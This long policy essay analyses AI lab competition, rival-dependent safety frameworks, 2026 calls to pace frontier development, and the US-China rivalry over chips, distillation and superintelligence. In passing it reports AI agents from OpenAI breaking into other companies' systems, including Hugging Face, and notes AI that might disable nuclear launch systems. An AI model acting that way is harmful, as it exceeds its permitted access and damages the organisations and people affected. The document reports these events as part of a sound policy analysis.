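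There is some evidence that one company's safety practices can lead its rivals to adopt similar ones. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was pressing companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that by Amodei's own account a race to the top can also work from second place, but objects that Anthropic is drawing others into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain if the best practices are still inadequate.

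The weakest step in the argument is the claim to be more careful than rivals. OpenAI's founders made this claim about Google, Anthropic's founders made it about OpenAI, and Musk has made it about all three. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, and none can easily tell whether it is one of them. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But to keep that promise, OpenAI would have to trust a rival's values, and its founders started the company because they distrusted a rival.

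### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both written safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 revision of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

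In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace.

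Conditions like these are reasonable in principle, since nobody wants to honour a promise that only helps a reckless competitor, but they make each company's safety depend on how it judges the others. Suppose two companies both start with safeguards at level 10, and each is willing to go down to one level above its rival. If they see each other accurately, neither moves. If each underestimates the other by two levels, the first sees its rival at 8 and drops to 9. The second then sees the first at 7 and drops to 8, so the first drops to 7, and so on. At every step, each sincerely believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first is therefore the most important part of its clause.

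The number of rivals also matters, because one careless company is enough to trigger the exception. If each of five rivals has an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing careless, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of several companies tried to change the conditions that discourage restraint. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

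Altman had recently paused OpenAI's model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei cited the same incident in September, along with AI's growing part in building its successors, when he called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that:

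- outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei admitted that company reports are not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

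Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. Musk and Hassabis also backed the general direction. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, had opposed slowing down, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September.

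Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked for legislation requiring frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The legislation would also let the government block dangerous training. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities.

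The leading companies seem to agree about the danger and, at least in public, about the need for common rules. Rivals who assumed the worst of each other would be unlikely to have responded this way. However, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Congress had not passed any such rules by early December.

### Sincere, or a way to hold rivals back?

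David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that they would ruin businesses making many small custom models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had also suggested that the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

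The point about costs is serious, and it could be right even if Amodei is completely sincere. The suspicion about Coxon needs much more support, because an employee's resignation followed by a chief executive's essay is what one would expect if both were worried.

Support from Altman and Musk is good evidence that Amodei's plan isn't just a trick against OpenAI or xAI. But it does little to answer Sacks, who accused large companies of ganging up on small ones. Anthropic replied in The Code that it tries to favour smaller competitors. It supported a California safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and it would prefer a system that slows the very best models while letting those behind catch up.

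Amodei's September essay says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a promise that a rival would have reason to examine closely. Slowing every company equally would keep Anthropic at or near the top, whereas slowing only the best models would shrink the leader's advantage. Once Congress starts drafting legislation, the option Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its motives than either essay. By the same reasoning, Altman's support is weaker evidence of public spirit if he thinks OpenAI is behind, because OpenAI would then gain from slowing the leader.

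Rivals can also judge a company's intent by what it gives up without being forced to. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by about six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a sustained policy of 14-day waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Both analyses use versions of the same forecasting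 model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer almost laughably small. Investors seem not to have minded it, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A single morning's price can move for many reasons, but a rise would be surprising if shareholders thought the company had made a large sacrifice. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have made the same offer.

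Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the pressure. The episode shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for its principles, but a company can care a great deal about surveillance and still want to reach superintelligence first. It also gave every company a recent example of competitors pursuing business that another had refused.

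### How far companies resemble states

AI companies know much more about each other than hostile governments do. Their engineers change employers, share friends and sign the same letters, and their secrets leak. Courts can force them to hand over documents and their leaders to testify. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described talks, held in the days after the board dismissed Altman, about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Two hostile states could hardly consider a merger as a way to end their rivalry.

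However, more information about a rival does not always give a company a fairer picture of it. People who leave a company in protest are the most likely to talk about its faults, and its competitors are the most likely to hire them. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well, but they had been unhappy there, and colleagues who stayed would have described it differently. A company that learns about a rival mainly from the rival's former staff will probably think worse of it than it deserves.

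The US government has also shown that it can stop American companies. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

Profit further weakens the analogy to the security dilemma, because a company that felt safe would still want its competitors' customers. If commercial rewards are large enough to put the companies in a prisoner's dilemma, Amodei and Altman may understand each other perfectly and still need someone else to make both companies stop racing.

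Competition law makes it harder for rival AI companies to agree to slow down. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly do good. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might not permit a coordinated pause. Safety is a poor defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

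Courts have reason to be suspicious of competitors who agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, which suggests what companies may do when they are free to agree on a pace. Courts will enforce most promises between companies, but they might strike down a promise between AI developers to slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Congress could grant a narrow antitrust exemption or impose the limits itself, and limits set by law would also bind companies that never agreed to them.

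An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would last, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

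## Are the United States and China misreading each other's AI plans?

Any agreement to slow AI development would have to fit both American and Chinese goals for AI. Both governments have published a good deal about those goals. The American documents are mostly about staying ahead of China, while the Chinese ones are mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

### What the two governments say they want

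In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too. The journalist Garrison Lovely found almost no evidence of this in the commission's report.

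The commission can only advise, and President Trump's main AI plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, set no target for AGI. It did call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. In the order creating it, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A Chinese analyst could easily take it for the commission's programme under another name. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In September Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote.

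In 2017, China set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans emphasise adoption. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent penetration of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no comparable goal for AGI. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 also emphasises adoption, along with self-reliance in chips. In July 2025, three days after the United States published its own AI plan, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

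One Chinese statement sounds more like the commission's. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. An American reader could therefore take the statement as declaring AGI a national goal or as commenting on ChatGPT, which had appeared five months earlier.

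The emphasis on adoption in China's public AI plans is probably sincere, although it may not be the whole policy. The plans are instructions as well as publicity, and local officials and state companies compete to meet their targets, so a misleading plan would misdirect a great deal of Chinese money and effort. Public plans are still weak evidence of secret ones, since a government hiding a superintelligence project would also publish something reassuring.

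### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence, at least yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not speak or act in public like a country in such a race. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), which concludes that the story of the race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

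Some of those people believe the story, but others have reasons to exaggerate it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies use fear of China to argue against regulating AI. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the country would lose the race without it. OpenAI warned the government that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches China's 2017 plan, which was about leading in AI generally and came out before the first GPT model existed. OpenAI could still be right, even though it profits from the warning.

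Abiri finds that people in China also use competition as an argument against regulation, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" seems a little strong. Both claims can be true if Chinese officials talk about competing in AI but not about reaching superintelligence first.

The best evidence that China is not rushing to build superintelligence is that it has turned away American AI chips. In the summer of 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling a weakened chip, the H20, in China, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. When Trump approved the much stronger H200 that December, Chinese customs officers at first held shipments at the border, and the government approved some purchases only later. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would presumably take every good chip it could get.

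Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be racing or not racing, and that the chance of a government behaving this way is 20 percent if it is racing and 50 percent if it is not. The observer should then lower the probability that China is racing from 50 percent to 29 percent. These numbers are invented, and the 50 percent chance for a government that is not racing may be too high, but the behavior would be uninformative only if it were equally likely in both cases. The strongest objection is that China may be preparing for a long race. Protecting Huawei's chips from American competition slows Chinese developers now but could leave them much less vulnerable in 2030.

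China's spending also suggests restraint, though less clearly. The national AI investment fund it set up in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. China put considerably more into chip manufacturing, with a fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. But low spending on AI data centres does not show restraint if China cannot get the chips to fill them. American export controls have made it harder for the United States to learn what China would do without them.

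China also regulates AI more than the United States does, and requires companies to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. These rules are only modest evidence of caution about superintelligence, because they largely concern political content and exempt research that stays inside a company.

China's armed forces are buying a lot of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University counted nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, steer drones and advise commanders. These systems could endanger Taiwan and the United States whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence. But the purchases are weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, since the Pentagon buys similar systems and in 2025 offered four American AI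 companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

China has also become more protective of its experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues say they do not yet see this kind of control on the scale used for nuclear weapons. But Chinese laboratories still release the weights of many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were guarding them as military secrets.

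Chinese models have also improved quickly. Abiri cites figures in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figures come from a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, so they may not reflect performance on the hardest tasks. Followers often catch up with fewer resources because the leader has already shown what works, so an American who infers from the closing gap that China is racing may be mistaken.

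China's government seems to want to lead in AI without depending on anyone else for it, but it does not seem to have bet on superintelligence. This could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if American talk of one takes hold.

### What the companies want

Companies in both countries are much more openly ambitious than their governments. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim for superintelligence, and Meta named a laboratory after it that summer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, and that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for it but money never had been. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53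 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

Wu's speech is the strongest public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but Alibaba sells cloud computing and has the same reasons as its American competitors to make enormous promises to investors. The speech does not prove that Beijing has a superintelligence project, just as American executives' speeches do not prove that Washington has one.

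The Communist Party has more power over Chinese companies than the White House has over American ones, so Beijing could probably adopt Alibaba's goal as its own faster than Washington could take over OpenAI. American officials are right to watch what Chinese companies can do, but it is a mistake to assume that the party already shares every company aim it has not forbidden, particularly when its officials have been making those companies wait for chips.

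Chinese observers could just as understandably make the reverse mistake and conclude that American AI companies and their government share one plan. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, at the White House on his second day in office. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But the government spent part of 2026 in open conflict with Anthropic.

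### Chips and metals

The longest-running AI dispute between the United States and China is about chips. Each government has described its own steps as protective and seen the other's as an attack.

| Date | Step | Stated reason | The rival's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | To keep them out of Chinese weapons and surveillance | The US is abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony |
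| July 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | National security | China is retaliating |
| 2 December 2024 | The US restricts the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklists 140 more organisations | To slow production of chips with military uses | The US calls ordinary trade a security matter |
| 3 December 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | National security | China is using its control of minerals as a weapon |
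| September 2025 | The US extends its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it | To close a loophole | The US is adding restrictions just after trade talks |
| October 2025 | China requires licences for foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths | To keep them out of foreign weapons | "China versus the world", in the words of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

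This looks very much like a spiral, but China's first reading in the table was partly right. Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in some technologies the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". The controls served a military purpose, but they also served a wider aim of keeping China behind, which Beijing recognized.

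The Chinese government wanted the country to make its own chips before the US export controls, and had set up its first large national chip fund in 2014. The controls made Chinese companies want this too. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to struggle with an inferior domestic chip when it could buy a better one from Nvidia.

American concessions have also been hard to interpret. When H20 sales to China were set to resume in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that it helped turn regulators against the chip. Chinese officials also summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" after members of Congress proposed tracking devices for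 exported chips. The proposal was meant to stop smuggling, but a suspicious buyer might think that a chip that can report its location could do other things too.

Rendall and colleagues cite the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. This inconsistency could also make American intentions harder to judge, since anyone in Beijing can take either the ban or the sale as the real policy.

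The United States most recently tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by training models in other countries' data centres. The new rule should make this harder, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees an unusually high risk that chips there will be diverted to China. Systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule's stated purpose is to keep sensitive technology from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI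 Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

China could easily have taken the timing of the chip export rule, issued ahead of Trump's visit, as deliberate pressure, and it may have been. The Commerce Department, which issued the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and that the council had directed its release. But the administration was also divided over chip sales, and Bessent had challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting earlier that month, so the rule could equally reflect one side winning an argument in Washington. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials expected some response from China, but the summit went ahead.

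### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

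Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. The Americans therefore think Chinese companies are taking work that cost billions of dollars, while the Chinese think Washington is relabeling ordinary engineering to justify more restrictions.

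Chip controls and distillation probably encourage each other, even if neither government wants a conflict. A company that cannot buy enough computing power has more reason to distill the models of one that can. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) relays a Reuters report that China is expanding distillation to work around the chip curbs. American officials then treat the distillation as a reason for tighter controls, and American laboratories watch their customers more closely. This gives Chinese companies more evidence that they cannot rely on American technology.

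The complaint is not necessarily a misreading. If Anthropic's figures are right, someone went to great trouble to disguise who was querying Claude, and people who think they are doing nothing wrong do not usually need to do that. Part of the disguise has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Even so, a company that evades one set of rules on this scale gives its rivals reason to doubt that it would follow others.

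It is less clear what distillation reveals about China's larger aims. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, there is less reason to fear that China is about to reach superintelligence first, because a model trained mainly on another model's answers will tend to follow it rather than pass it. Distillation could still shorten an American lead enough to matter, and it may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Those are good reasons to stop it, even if the Chinese companies doing it only want to sell cheap chatbots.

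### Two summits and two vocabularies

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these seventh and adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

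The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", a term Trump prefers, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list says "AI" throughout. The two official texts are otherwise nearly identical, as the side-by-side comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

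| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions, discussed in November | Humans should always be involved | AI should stay "always under human control" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" so broadly that it includes a programme that sorts photographs. An American promise to win at super intelligence may therefore only be a promise to sell good software. A Chinese analyst who translated it literally would report that the president had committed the United States to building a superintelligence. How often officials use the word was never a good measure of their plans, and for American officials it is now useless.

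The incident channel could be the most valuable result because it could let each side find out how the other had interpreted an event. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, finding this out prevents a lasting conflict. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack, but only if Beijing believed the caller. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what either side would have to disclose.

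At both summits, Xi sounded keener on rules than Trump. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that in September Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement in November. This is only weak evidence that China is more cautious, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. Xi would have reason to ask for such a rule even if he cared nothing about safety.

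The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November left more room for different accounts. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control.

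A day later Bessent was more specific, saying that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and counting this among the trip's main achievements (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

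In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement covered only that decision, but each side could hold the other to the same words. Bessent's version lacks such shared wording. An American officer might think that a person who approves a list of targets each morning is "involved", while a Chinese officer expects a person to approve every strike. Each could then accuse the other of breaking a promise that neither had made in that form.

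### Which model fits?

The supposed race to superintelligence fits the spiral model best. American politicians and companies have said that China is racing to build superintelligence, though there is little public evidence of this, and have used the claim to argue for going faster themselves. If China responds by starting to race, they will seem to have been right all along. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, says Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind.

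Part of the chip dispute also fits the spiral model. Several steps came within days of a step by the other side, and each government could give a defensive reason for its own. In October 2025 the United States suspended its extended blacklist for a year, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. A year later the truce still held. An aggressor that saw every concession as weakness would probably have raised its demands by then.

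American hawks have a case for interpreting that October differently. China threatened to cut off minerals that American industry needed, and Washington gave way on a security measure. If Beijing concluded that such threats work, it has good reason to make another, as the deterrence model predicts. China's ambition to lead in AI and make its own chips also fits this model better, because it predates the American controls and would probably continue if they were lifted. The distillation campaign fits better too, if the companies continued it after their American rivals objected.

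Chinese officials could also apply the deterrence model to the United States. A government that says it wants unchallenged dominance is describing a goal beyond security, and a Chinese official who believed it would expect any concession to bring further demands. US officials might reply that their country needs dominance to be safe. If so, the two countries face what Jervis called a deep security dilemma, which better communication would not resolve.

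The two models imply different policies for different parts of the rivalry. Advanced chips accumulate, so selling them to China would be a serious mistake if it turned out to be hostile. That is a reasonable case for export controls even if China is not racing now. Publicly claiming that China is racing to superintelligence offers no such protection. To tell whether China has started racing, Americans could watch for a government project that gathers the country's scarce chips in one place, or an order for Chinese laboratories to stop publishing their best models.

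## Could fear of a rival's lead trigger an attack on its AI projects?

A state that thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence could try to stop it by sabotage or force. Whether this seems worthwhile depends on three probabilities: that the rival really is close, that superintelligence would let it dominate everyone else, and that an attack would prevent this. The expected benefit of attacking is the product of these probabilities and the loss that domination would bring. For example, if the loss is 100 and each probability is 0.5, the expected benefit is 12.5. The state can compare this with the expected harm it would suffer from attacking, including retaliation. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better information, which is valuable if an attack next year would work as well as one today.

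### The case that superintelligence would be decisive

Many people who expect an AI race think the winner would very probably dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they think the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, partly through new cyberweapons, drones and missile defences, and partly through an economy in which AI agents do the work of skilled employees.

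According to Katzke and Futerman, this could happen only if the leader's military power rose very suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to overwhelm its rivals. An AI at level 30 on some scale of ability might let a country overwhelm one whose AI is at level 15, but give it little advantage over one at level 29. A rival that can steal the leader's models may never fall far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies generally reached only the second or third of five security levels, the highest of which means withstanding a determined effort by a powerful state. Military strength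 also depends on having many weapons, and even a brilliantly designed drone has to be manufactured. But they don't rule out that AI could improve its own training methods quickly enough to create a very large lead.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that economic growth from AI would not enable the United States to conquer China, or the reverse, because both have nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country normally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step, which is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion even though its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon or a defence that stopped every one.

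A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads and hit them all at about the same time. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 13 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 99.9 percent would still leave an 18 percent chance that at least one weapon survives, which could mean the loss of a city. The attacker could not test the operation beforehand, so it would not know these percentages. Fearon adds that the defender could make the task harder by using decoys or by hiding missile submarines in large lakes where foreign navies can't follow.

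Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across borders. An AI might also try to disable the system that carries launch orders. To prevent this, Fearon suggests cutting the system off from outside networks and combining strong encryption with paper tables of random codes. The paper tables seem especially sensible now that AI models have found weaknesses in some widely used encryption, because no mathematics can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once.

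Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. He is less reassuring about a sudden leap in AI, because the threatened country would need time to build extra submarines or rewire its command system. He also accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent values less than its own survival. For the United States, that might include Taiwan. If AI made a first strike even slightly more likely to succeed, both sides might build more weapons and become more nervous in a crisis.

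In the opening example, a leader persuaded by Fearon might lower their estimate of the chance of domination from 0.5 to 0.05. The expected benefit of attacking would then fall from 12.5 to 1.25.

### What leaders believe

Leaders may not be persuaded, however. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect of it. A leader who believed that a rival was about to neutralise his nuclear weapons would have the same motive to attack whether or not he was right.

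Katzke and Futerman use this to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race say that superintelligence would be decisive and that China knows it. If so, China has reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival and to consider attacking before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman call this attack preemptive, although by the usual definition it is preventive. They cite Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", which would not reassure a Chinese planner because the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

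They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have little reason to hurry. The United States might conceal its progress, which is hard with enormous data centres and thousands of employees. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that an attack was not worth the danger, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Stealing American models would let China erase the lead, but preventing the theft would make force more tempting. Gathering the project in one heavily guarded place would also give an attacker a single target.

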